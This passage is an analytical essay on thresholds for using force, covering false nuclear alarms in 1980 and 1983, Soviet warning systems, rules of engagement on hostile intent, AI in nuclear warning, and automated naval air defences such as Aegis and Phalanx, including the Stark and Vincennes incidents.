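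The chip failed in a machine that put NORAD's warning data into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

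Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This triggered further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to President Carter, and a real missile from Russia would have landed by then.

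Three days later the fault recurred, and the software NORAD had added to detect it failed to catch it. SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, but that there were enough human safeguards to prevent any offensive action based on false information. He was also concerned that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

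Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the United States had not been close to launching. This seems right, since several steps and the president's decision lay between starting engines and war. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the incidents, argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a serious crisis, might have made officers more nervous, and that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape hid design problems. The senators also asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

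The most revealing fix after June 1980 raised SAC's threshold for alerting its crews. The duty officer had been under orders to alert them on any indication of attack, but now, in most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed. Until then, the two-sensor rule had protected the decision to launch, but a single corrupted message could trigger the precautions that came before it. NORAD also stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, false reports were still occurring in the mid-1980s.

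### September 1983

The Soviet Union also had a false alarm in September 1983, when its warning system malfunctioned and indicated incoming American missiles. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) says that only a duty officer's doubts prevented a retaliatory launch. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said that the new satellite system had reported five missiles, that he did not believe the United States would start a war with so few, and that he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from clouds triggered the alarm.

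The evidence does not establish that Petrov alone prevented a launch. Much of the story comes from his own account, and he could not have fired anything himself. The top Soviet leaders held the codes that released the missiles, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015. If Petrov had reported the alarm as real, it would have gone to leaders who had no more than ten minutes to decide. That would still have been dangerous, because the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and already feared an American first strike.

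Petrov assumed that a real attack would open with more than five missiles. The assumption happened to lead him to the right judgment, but an attacker who knew of it could have opened with five.

### RYaN and Perimeter

In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the agency's main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Soviet intelligence officers abroad began to look for signs of such preparations under a programme called RYaN, which a CIA (1997) study dates to 1981. The name, also written VRYAN, came from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

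The KGB had also been running a computer model under this name since 1979. According to the advisory board's review, it held 40,000 weighted items of data, and about 200 employees kept it up to date. The model set the combined military, economic and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. At a score of 60 the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike, 70 gave a comfortable margin, and 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

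The score was very indirect evidence of an attack. Analysts assumed that the United States might strike if it became decisively stronger, so they measured strength. The inputs reportedly reflected what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, and they included the Soviet state budget, labour force and currency reserves. A weak Soviet economy could therefore push the score towards 40 even if the United States had made no preparations for war. The model was a threshold for preventive force, set at the stage of an attack when the adversary holds the capability.

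According to a partly censored passage in the review, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no link between the model and military plans. The KGB reportedly sent the model's results to the Politburo every month, but the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model. The evidence therefore supports calling 40 an alarm level, but not a trigger for attack. The board suspected that the number appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers.

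Shrinking warning times made these fears worse. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased the Soviet Union's warning of American land-based missiles from about 13 minutes to about 30. NATO then began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would give Moscow only 8 minutes' warning. The planners overestimated the missile's range, which was too short to reach Moscow.

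In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond in kind. The board thought they had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. In 1984 American intelligence dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board disagreed, and recommended that analysts estimate both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly.

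The Soviet Union developed Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders before they could respond. If contact with the leaders had been lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit firing orders to missiles across the country. The system was semi-automatic because people remained in the bunker, but Blair was uneasy that so few people had so much power and that most of the process was automated.

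Perimeter's threshold was in one respect much stricter than that of launch on warning, because it required actual explosions. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm, since killing him would not prevent retaliation. But the system also adds more sensors and computers that can fail, and if they fail during a crisis, there may be no leader left to correct them. According to the National Security Archive, only Russian declassification could settle how the system evolved.

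### New thresholds in law and doctrine

A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with prior orders would carry this out. Its condition is also looser than Perimeter's, which required nuclear explosions, and a conventional strike on the leadership might meet it. Other parts of the law allow nuclear use when North Korea judges certain attacks to be imminent. The automatic response is presumably meant to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim Jong Un at the start of a war. But it also means that an attack on his command posts, intended to prevent a nuclear strike, could trigger one.

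Russia's doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to reliable information that ballistic missiles were heading for its territory. In November 2024 Vladimir Putin approved a version that extended this to a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons, once they cross the Russian border. These weapons are mostly conventional, and radar cannot show whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead. The doctrine does not define "mass". Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without a nuclear reply, so the text permits Russia's president to use nuclear weapons but does not commit him to it. It may be deliberately vague, much as the Reagan administration wanted to keep the Soviets uncertain.

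These changes come as formal restraints weaken. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Members of Congress have since debated more modest measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Launch notices can help prevent false alarms by telling warning crews which missiles to expect.

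### Pledges of human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision itself, so it would still allow an AI system to report to a president that an attack was under way, with six minutes left to respond.

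The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as executing it. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. These commitments don't specify what the human must be able to see. In June 1980 the officers on duty could reject the computer's message because they had a separate view of the sensors. An officer who saw only the computer's conclusion could still have approved or rejected it, but with little basis for either, and automation bias would have made approval more likely.

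### AI in nuclear warning

The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command and warning network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on that network. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders process information faster but must never make decisions for them. Erskine and Miller describe the connection between AI and nuclear weapons as an emerging reality.

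There is a good case that AI would reduce false alarms. Warning crews handle thousands of harmless events a year, and a system could learn from these what a space launch, a test or a falling rocket body looks like, then compare a new reading with all of them in seconds. It could also notice at once that a display showing 220 missiles landing made no sense if no sensor had detected their launch. The time saved would give the president longer to decide, which nearly all critics of launch on warning want.

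Testers can prove that such a system works for ordinary events, but proving it for rare ones is harder. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 independent harmless events without an error, and Hart and Goldwater counted more routine conferences than that in 18 months. But the alarms that reached senior officers were rare and unlike one another. A system trained on the first three would have had no example of the later alarm caused by a chip writing twos into a test message.

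Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so there are no real cases of missed attacks. Developers have to use tests and simulations, which contain only the attacks their designers thought of, and an enemy would try to find another. A more capable model does not remove this problem, because there would still be no real attacks to check its answers against. Developers could give the system a very low false-alarm rate by training it to doubt everything unusual, but nobody could measure how many attacks it would then miss.

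AI's place in the network matters as much as its accuracy. If one model combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, an error in the model affects both, and the calculation moves from the 91% case towards the 1% case. Keeping the two feeds separate and adding the model's assessment alongside them would preserve the check that worked in 1980. But the crews would take longer, losing some of the time savings that are the main reason for using AI.

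## From the 1980s: rules of engagement and hostile intent

In the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, but a captain at sea or a sergeant at a checkpoint may have to decide alone, and in less time, whether someone approaching means to attack. Governments prepare them for this with rules of engagement. NATO's reference document, MC 362/1, as quoted by the Dutch defence ministry lawyer Boddens Hosang, defines these as directives on when and how military units may use force "or actions which might be construed as provocative". The definition includes provocation because a ship's crew may take a radar lock for the start of an attack, even though it does no damage.

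### Who issues the rules

The American secretary of defence approves a set of standing rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. They apply to operations outside American territory, in peace or war, until someone rescinds them. For a particular mission, commanders add "supplemental measures", which either limit force or permit actions that normally need higher approval. According to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, the regional command usually writes the first detailed version, and each headquarters below adapts it, through as many as nine levels, until soldiers receive a pocket-sized card. Commanders at every level may tighten the rules on their own authority, but they must tell the secretary if they restrict something the secretary has approved.

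The Joint Chiefs issued peacetime rules for ships in 1981 and for all the services in 1986. In October 1983, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at a barracks in Beirut. The sentries nearest the building had unloaded rifles, as their orders required, while marines guarding the embassy elsewhere in the city carried a different card with looser rules. The first edition under the present name, the Standing Rules of Engagement, appeared in 1994, followed by others in 2000 and 2005.

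The Pentagon had planned to publish a revision of the 2005 edition, CJCSI 3121.01B, in 2014, but the U.S. Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) was still teaching the 2005 text. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promised in 2025 to end "politically correct and overbearing" rules, and complained again about "stupid rules of engagement" on 2 March 2026, as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported. Three days later, *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still described the 2005 instruction as the core of American practice. The Pentagon had therefore announced no replacement by then, although it could have changed classified parts or the rules for single missions. Speeches can also change how a captain reads an unchanged rule, a form of threshold drift that outsiders would struggle to detect.

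### What the American rules permit

The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy of the 2005 instruction in response to a freedom-of-information request. The instruction defines hostile intent as "the threat of imminent use of force". Hostile acts and hostile intent can be directed against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has chosen to protect. Both terms also cover force that would impede the mission of American troops, so a threat may count as hostile intent even if nobody's life is in danger.

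| Basis for using force | What the unit must see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unit self-defence | A hostile act or hostile intent against the unit or other American forces nearby | The unit's commander |
| National self-defence | The same, against the United States, its forces or, in some cases, its citizens, their property or commercial assets | Unit commanders, within limits that the censors removed |
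| Collective self-defence | The same, against foreign forces or people the United States has chosen to defend | Only the president or the defence secretary can authorise it |
| Declared hostile force | Only that the target belongs to that force | Officials whom the released text does not identify |

Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, nobody has to judge what a particular boat or soldier is about to do. In July 2026 American forces struck more than 60 Iranian small boats in and around the Strait of Hormuz, in what Naval Today's *US forces strike more than 60 Iran's small attack boats* (2026) called a wave of retaliatory strikes. Crews carrying out such an order need to know whose boats they are hitting, while a captain defending a ship against a single boat when no such declaration applies has to decide what the boat's crew intends.

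A unit commander has a right and an "obligation" to defend the unit. The wording on de-escalation is softer, in that the other side "should be warned" and given the chance to withdraw when time and circumstances permit. The response may be more violent than the act that provoked it, as long as it does not exceed what is required.

The American instruction departs most from the Caroline test in how it defines necessity. Webster required a state to prove necessity and the lack of any alternative in addition to the immediacy of the danger. Under the instruction, necessity exists whenever a force commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A commander who has found hostile intent has therefore already met the necessity condition, and only the guideline on de-escalation directs attention to gentler options. This definition is easier to apply in a few seconds than a test with several parts,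 but it makes the decision to use force depend almost entirely on the judgement of intent.

### An attack that need not be immediate

The instruction tells commanders to judge imminence from all the facts they know at the time, and adds that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". This is sometimes common sense. A man burying a bomb beside a road may not kill anyone until the next day, but troops who wait until then will probably have lost the chance to stop him. But the definition sets no time limit, so it can cover an attack ten minutes or a week away and let a unit act while its opponent is still preparing.

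The drafters defined "imminent" more narrowly in an annex on operations against drug traffickers, where it means that all available facts indicate a hostile action "is about to occur". That definition governs when American personnel must stay away from a raid, not when they may shoot.

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) criticised the general definition as vague and broader than earlier American rules. It drew on dozens of interviews, including some with soldiers who remembered little or no training specifically on hostile intent. It also cited UN figures from Afghanistan on air strikes, searches such as night raids, and the defence of convoys and checkpoints, all of which often depend on judging intent. From 2008 to 2013 these operations killed 2,050 civilians, about 70% of all the civilians killed by the Afghan government and its allies.

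These deaths are weaker evidence against the definition than the total suggests. In the yearly UN counts, 1,513 of them came from air strikes and only 205 from the defence of convoys and checkpoints, where soldiers most obviously have to guess at a stranger's intent. No public source shows how many deaths in any of the groups followed from a wrong judgement of hostile intent. The yearly total also fell from 593 in 2008 to 186 in 2013, although the standing definition did not change. The clinic partly credits tactical directives, orders in which senior commanders in Afghanistan restricted air strikes, night raids and force at checkpoints. A general can thus raise the threshold for his troops without changing the definition, but his directive applies only to that war.

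A broad definition can also change which procedure a strike must follow. CBS News reported that US Africa Command divides its air strikes into deliberate ones, which lawyers and senior officials vet in several stages, and defensive ones, which protect American or designated partner forces in "imminent danger". The more situations a commander can describe as imminent danger, the more strikes can proceed as self-defence without the longer review.

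### Inferring intent

Warship crews can't observe intent directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Censors blacked out the American lists of indicators for ships and aircraft, and the released text breaks off just before explaining when a missile-armed aircraft may show hostile intent. The lists are secret so that an opponent can't use them to come as close as possible without setting off a response, but this also means innocent crews can't learn what to avoid.

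The indicators that navies commonly use are no secret in outline.

| Indicator | Why it suggests an attack | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Course towards the ship | Most attackers have to get within range | A sea lane or air route passes the ship, or the crew is lost, in distress or defecting |
| High speed | It leaves the defender less time | Smugglers and coastguards also use fast boats, and airliners are always fast |
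| Radar lock | Some weapons need it before launch | The other crew may be practising, or trying to intimidate |
| Ignored warnings | Most innocent crews would answer or turn away | The crew may not hear, may not understand, or may not realise that the warning is for them |
| Manned or uncovered weapons | The crew is ready to fire | The crew may be afraid of the warship, whose own guns are manned |

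The American instruction itself lists several of the innocent explanations. It tells commanders to consider whether an aircraft is in distress, lost or hijacked before firing on it. They should also consider whether it is a drone, though the released text does not explain how this should affect the decision. Pilots sent to identify an unknown aircraft must avoid startling its crew.

Several indicators together are weaker evidence than they seem if one innocent cause could produce them all. An airliner whose route passes over a warship flies towards it at high speed and may not be listening on a military frequency. Deliberate harassment is even harder to tell from a real attack, because a boat's crew that wants to frighten a warship will imitate an attack. The indicators can then show that the boat is hostile in the everyday sense without showing that it will fire. Intelligence about the crew's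 orders might settle the question, but a captain rarely has it.

The instruction also requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to review plans for military deception if another country could interpret them as hostile intent. A captain who turns sharply or switches on a radar in an emergency could also be misread, but no similar review is possible then.

### How allies differ

Gaston (2019) notes in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that few states have fully set out the standards by which their forces may defend themselves. NATO and Britain have revealed enough for a rough comparison with the United States.

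MC 362/1 treats an attack as imminent when the need to defend is "manifest, instant and overwhelming", which is close to Webster's wording of 1841. If hostile intent falls short of an imminent attack, NATO's member governments can authorise force against it for a given operation by including particular numbered rules in the mission's orders. The American instruction leaves much of that decision to the commander on the spot.

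NATO forces can have different thresholds for using force even under these common rules. Rules of engagement generally state that they do not limit the inherent right of self-defence, as Boddens Hosang explains. Countries interpret that right differently, so members of an alliance can agree on every rule for a mission and still disagree about when their ships may defend themselves.

British forces base self-defence largely on ordinary criminal law. Card Alpha, which many British soldiers have carried, allows them to fire at a person who is committing or "about to commit" an act likely to endanger life, if there is no other way to prevent it. This restores the requirement that there be no alternative, and a threat to the mission alone would not justify firing. British law is more lenient about mistakes, however. A court takes the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be, even if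 he was wrong, and decides whether the force was reasonable on that basis.

The International Institute of Humanitarian Law published the San Remo handbook on rules of engagement in 2009 as a drafting tool for any country or coalition to use. It offers sample rules with blanks for details such as whom a rule covers. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists it with MC 362/1 among the templates lawyers use as a basis for an operation's rules. The handbook helps allies see where they differ, but they may still disagree on what "imminent" means.

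### An armed boat closing on a warship

In June 2023 the American destroyer USS McFaul and the British frigate HMS Lancaster responded when Iranian boats harassed a ship in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US Navy says Iran boats 'harassed' ship in Strait of Hormuz* (Gambrell, 2023). Suppose, using invented figures, that a boat heads for one of two such warships at 40 knots, carrying a machine gun and short-range rockets that are dangerous from about 1,000 metres. At that speed the boat covers 1,000 metres in about 49 seconds.

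At 3,000 metres the warship sends a radio warning and sounds its siren, but the boat does not answer. At 2,000 metres the boat ignores flares, and lookouts see a man standing behind the machine gun, which points at the sky.

An American captain could find hostile intent at this point. The boat has the means to attack, is heading for the ship, and has ignored a radio call, a siren and flares. The captain does not have to believe that the boat will fire in the next few seconds. He has followed the guideline on de-escalation by warning the boat while there was time, and waiting would use up the 49 seconds he has left to stop it before its rockets are in range.

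A British captain watching the same boat could decide that its crew is not yet about to endanger life. The gun is not aimed, Iranian boats often come close and turn away, and there is still time for warning shots or a change of course. If the gunner swings the weapon towards the bridge at 1,000 metres, the British captain may fire too, but he has far less time to stop the attack.

American and British rules differ in how much room they leave for firing early, but they do not make either firing or holding fire inevitable. In April 2020 Iranian boats passed within 10 yards of an American coastguard cutter in the Gulf, and the Americans held their fire. A British captain who knew of a planned suicide attack might well shoot at 2,000 metres.

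The difference would remain even if the two ships were working together. American ships under foreign command follow the coalition's rules for the mission but keep their own rules for self-defence, even while officials try to resolve an inconsistency between the two. The boat's crew may have learned from earlier encounters with the British that 2,000 metres is safe, and may then approach an American ship just as closely. For anyone outside the coalition, the safe distance depends on which of its ships would use force soonest, and they may not know which ship that is.

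### Whose right is it?

Suppose the American captain sinks the boat, and investigators conclude that its crew had only meant to frighten him. Critics of the hostile-intent rule object that a relatively junior officer has used force against another country's armed forces, which the UN Charter permits states to do when they face an armed attack. Under the gravity requirement from *Nicaragua*, a brief exchange of fire at sea may well not count as an armed attack, let alone the mere prospect of one. The concern is greater because the limits on national self-defence are censored, so the public cannot tell when a unit commander may act on behalf of the whole country.

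Defenders of the rule reply that unit self-defence is a separate, older right. Warships were protecting themselves long before 1945, and nobody expected their captains to consult a government while under fire. The Court's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel* gives this some support. Albanian guns had fired at British cruisers in 1946, and the judges accepted that Britain could later send warships through the same strait with their crews at action stations, ready to fire back if fired on again. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court also left open whether mining a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

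These precedents show that a ship may shoot back, which few critics dispute. They give much weaker support for firing at a boat that has not fired, and weaker still if the expected attack need not be immediate. The argument from age also creates a problem for anyone who wants to read imminence broadly. If unit self-defence is separate from Article 51, its limits have to come from the practice of ships and units, and a government's arguments for striking another country early do not widen those limits. If it is part of Article 51, it has to meet the Court's requirement of a grave attack, except on the American view that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack.

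The American military lawyer Gary Corn, in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense*, accepts that troops need authority to defend themselves but thinks the standing rules are wrong to apply a single framework, taken from the law on resort to force, to the nation, the unit and the individual soldier. In his view this mistake, together with years of fighting insurgents, led forces to treat attacks on the enemy as self-defence. He would base the defence of units and soldiers on the public authority that a state gives its forces, and keep it separate from the state's own right of self-defence. Under this approach a captain could still fire at the boat, but the government could not justify the shot merely by citing what it may do when the whole country is under threat.

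## From the 1980s: air defences that fire automatically

A crew has less time to respond to a missile than to an approaching boat, and a missile has nobody aboard to heed a warning. Since the 1980s armed forces have therefore made part of the judgement in advance, by programming it into computers. The best-documented systems are American: Phalanx, the close-in gun; Aegis, which the Vincennes carried; and Patriot, a ground-based missile system that entered service in January 1984. All three can fire at a target that no operator has selected. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from a Washington think tank, traces the idea to 1945, when mass attacks by Japanese suicide pilots off Okinawa prompted the American military to start automating air defence.

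### From a radar echo to a missile

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for ship manuals, lists the functions of a combat system, from detecting an object to checking whether a shot has worked. The sequence up to firing is roughly as follows.

1. Detect: the radar picks up an echo, and software decides whether it comes from an object or from waves, birds or weather.
2. Track: the software joins successive echoes into a numbered track with a position, course, speed and altitude.
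3. Identify: the system sends a coded radio challenge, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Silence may mean an enemy, but also a broken transponder or missing codes. Phalanx leaves this step out and judges by movement alone.
4. Evaluate the threat: the software works out which tracks could harm the ship or base, and how soon.
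5. Assign a weapon: it calculates which weapon can reach the target, and the last moment at which a launch would still work.
6. Fire, or wait for an operator: the mode that the crew has chosen decides which.

An order such as "defend the ship against missiles" can enter this sequence only as numbers. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, Kleczkowska (2023) objects to the common statement that such weapons select their targets. In her view they only detect targets, because they fire when sensor readings match criteria that people have programmed. She concludes that the legality of a shot depends mostly on the programming and on the decision to switch the weapon on. This puts the responsibility in the right place, but, as she also points out, the people who choose the criteria cannot foresee every situation. Most of the accidents below happened in unforeseen situations.

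### Rules the captain sets in advance

Aegis crews use the term "doctrine statements" for their programmed criteria, which are if-then rules that the captain approves and can switch on or off. The Department of Defense report on the airliner's downing includes several that were active on the Vincennes, although censors removed some of their limits.

| Purpose | If a track is | Then Aegis |
|---|---|---|
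| Identification | Unidentified, at least 30 miles away, at least 55,000 feet up, and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots | Labels it "assumed enemy" |
| Distant air alert | Approaching by air, 45 to 55 miles away | Alerts an operator |
| Close air alert | Approaching by air, 15 to 30 miles away | Alerts an operator |
| Distant surface alert | A vessel 15 to 25 miles away that will pass within 4 miles | Alerts an operator |
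| Close surface alert | A vessel 5 to 15 miles away that will pass within 2 miles | Alerts an operator |
| Interrogation | More than 5 miles away | Sends an IFF challenge every minute |

These rules have sharp cutoffs, so a boat ten miles away sets off an alert if it will pass at 1.9 miles but not if it will pass at 2.1 miles.

These statements only label tracks and alert people, but others can fire weapons. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies autonomous weapons, described four levels of control in Aegis in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In manual mode, operators carry out the engagement. In "Semi-Auto", the system prepares a firing solution and a person decides whether to fire. In "Auto SM", the system does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In "Auto-Special", the system fires at anything that meets the statement's conditions unless a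 person stops it. A captain can apply different levels to different threats, such as allowing automatic fire only at fast, low missiles from one direction.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A Patriot engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A very low threshold for firing made sense for Safeguard because a missed warhead could destroy a city, while a false alarm would have done little harm, as nothing friendly was likely to be in the way. Patriot works in lower airspace, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where a false alarm can do much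 more harm. When Patriot entered service, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the Gulf War of 1991 they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step.

Phalanx has a separate "hold fire" setting, which prevents it from firing in automatic mode. On the day the Vincennes shot down the airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with hold fire on. American policy requires senior review for many other autonomous weapons but exempts defences of this kind, provided that operators can supervise and stop them.

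### Judging a track by its movement

Much of threat evaluation is geometry. The closest point of approach is the shortest distance at which a track will pass the ship if it keeps its present course. Let r be the distance to the track, v its speed, and θ the angle between its course and a straight line to the ship. If the ship is barely moving by comparison, then:

closest distance = r × sin θ

time until then = r × cos θ / v

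A track 30 km from the ship and heading straight for it at 250 metres per second will arrive in 120 seconds. If its course is 10 degrees off, it will pass 5.2 km from the ship after 118 seconds, and if it is 30 degrees off, it will pass 15 km away after 104 seconds.

A small predicted closest distance to the ship is good evidence that a missile is attacking, because a missile has to hit the ship. It is weaker evidence about an aircraft, which can launch a missile from far away. The Stark's crew mistakenly took comfort from how far away the Iraqi fighter would pass. The important distance for such an aircraft is the range of its weapon, and once within that range it may not need to change course again to attack.

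Airliners and subsonic cruise missiles both fly at around 250 metres per second, so speed does little to distinguish them. Altitude is a better guide, because many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the sea. The Vincennes inquiry called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, and thought that ships were unlikely to judge an aircraft above 25,000 feet to be a threat. But an airliner that has just taken off from a coastal airport is still below that height. Its civil transponder code also proves little, because a military pilot can send one too.

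Software can combine these signs into a ranking or a score, though the weights are secret. Giving more weight to a missing IFF reply will catch more attackers but put friendly pilots with broken transponders in greater danger.

### A budget of eighty seconds

Suppose a track is 30 km away, approaching at 250 metres per second, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 10 km. It will cover those 20 km in 80 seconds. If an interceptor needs 40 seconds to leave the ship and reach the target, the crew has 40 seconds to judge what the track is. The interceptor time is realistic, because on the Vincennes 17 seconds passed between the captain turning the firing key and the launch, and the missile then flew for 21 seconds.

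Forty seconds leaves little time for checking. One of the radio warnings from the Vincennes was about 50 words long, which takes some 20 seconds to read out, and the pilot would then need time to understand it and turn. At twice the speed, the track would cover the 20 km in 40 seconds, leaving no time to judge.

A crew cannot always gain time by looking further away, because the curve of the earth hides low missiles. A common formula for how far a radar can see, with heights in metres, is:

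distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

A radar 16 metres up can see a missile flying at 4 metres from about 25 km away. From that distance, a missile travelling at 300 metres per second takes 82 seconds to arrive, and one travelling at 800 metres per second takes 31 seconds. The faster missile would arrive in less time than the 38 seconds the Vincennes needed after its captain had decided.

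Automating the early steps can give people more time to decide whether to fire. If software takes 5 seconds instead of 20 to build and identify a track, the crew gains 15 seconds for that decision. Automatic fire removes the human decision as well, so the two uses of automation need separate justifications.

### USS Stark, 1987: a gun kept in manual

The Stark did not use Phalanx, its automatic defence, against the two Exocet missiles that hit it. Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute at targets within about a mile, and experts described it as the only system on board that could stop a missile at close range, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet crosses a mile in roughly five seconds, which gives Phalanx time to fire about 250 rounds.

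The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). This was a defensible threshold in a crowded gulf, but only if somebody was ready to operate the gun. The U.S. Navy inquiry found that on the evening of 17 May 1987 the technician responsible for the gun and for a fire-control radar had left the room on personal business. The equipment that should have tracked aircraft automatically from the air-search radar was also out of order.

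The crew began to react at 21.07, when an officer noticed that the Iraqi fighter had turned. At about 21.08, as the pilot was firing his second missile, the crew radioed to ask who he was and put Phalanx into stand-by. The ship's fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft at 21.09, but the crew never fired a weapon. A lookout had reported an incoming missile, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute nobody passed this on to the officer in charge.

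The operators failed, and the manual setting made the consequences of their failure much worse. In automatic mode the gun might have stopped at least one missile, though nobody can be sure. Yet the Navy's best-known change afterwards was to the rules of engagement, which had already allowed the crew to fire. The aftermath influenced the captain of the Vincennes fourteen months later, and the inquiry into that ship's actions listed the attack on the Stark among his reasons for firing.

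### USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, misread

Aegis recorded everything its sensors and consoles did, so investigators could compare the airliner's movements with what the crew believed. All times are Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending a civil code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
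| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still sending only a civil code | An Iranian F-14 fighter, sending a military code |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet and climbing | An F-14 that ignored warnings; some later recalled it descending |
| 06:54 | 12 miles away at 12,370 feet and climbing, at 380 knots | An F-14 descending towards the ship and speeding up |
| 06:54:43 | The first missile hits at 8 miles and 13,500 feet | A fighter shot down |

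The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had pointed his IFF equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Unusual radio conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground.

The aircraft never descended, but one petty officer kept announcing that it was, shouting by the end, while his own console showed it climbing. Navy doctors attributed this to "scenario fulfilment", meaning that once he was sure it was an F-14 on an attack run, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so officers had to read it from small screens or trust what others called out. The senior air-defence officer repeated the petty officer's reports to the captain without looking at the screen in front of him.

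Some people correctly suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible comair", meaning a commercial airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, the captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, and members of his crew were talking excitedly about an airliner.

An operator labelled Flight 655 "assumed enemy" by hand, following a written order that covered every track from Iran. The computer's own identification rule was far narrower, covering only tracks above 55,000 feet and 1,150 knots, so it never applied to the airliner. Investigators also recorded that no target set off the alert rules, which is odd because the airliner flew through the whole of the 15-to-30-mile band.

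Aegis also required several confirmations before it would fire. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar beam for guiding the missiles, but the request failed because the officer above him had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" when the console was prompting him to select a weapon. The checks enforced the correct sequence of button presses but did not test whether the target was hostile.

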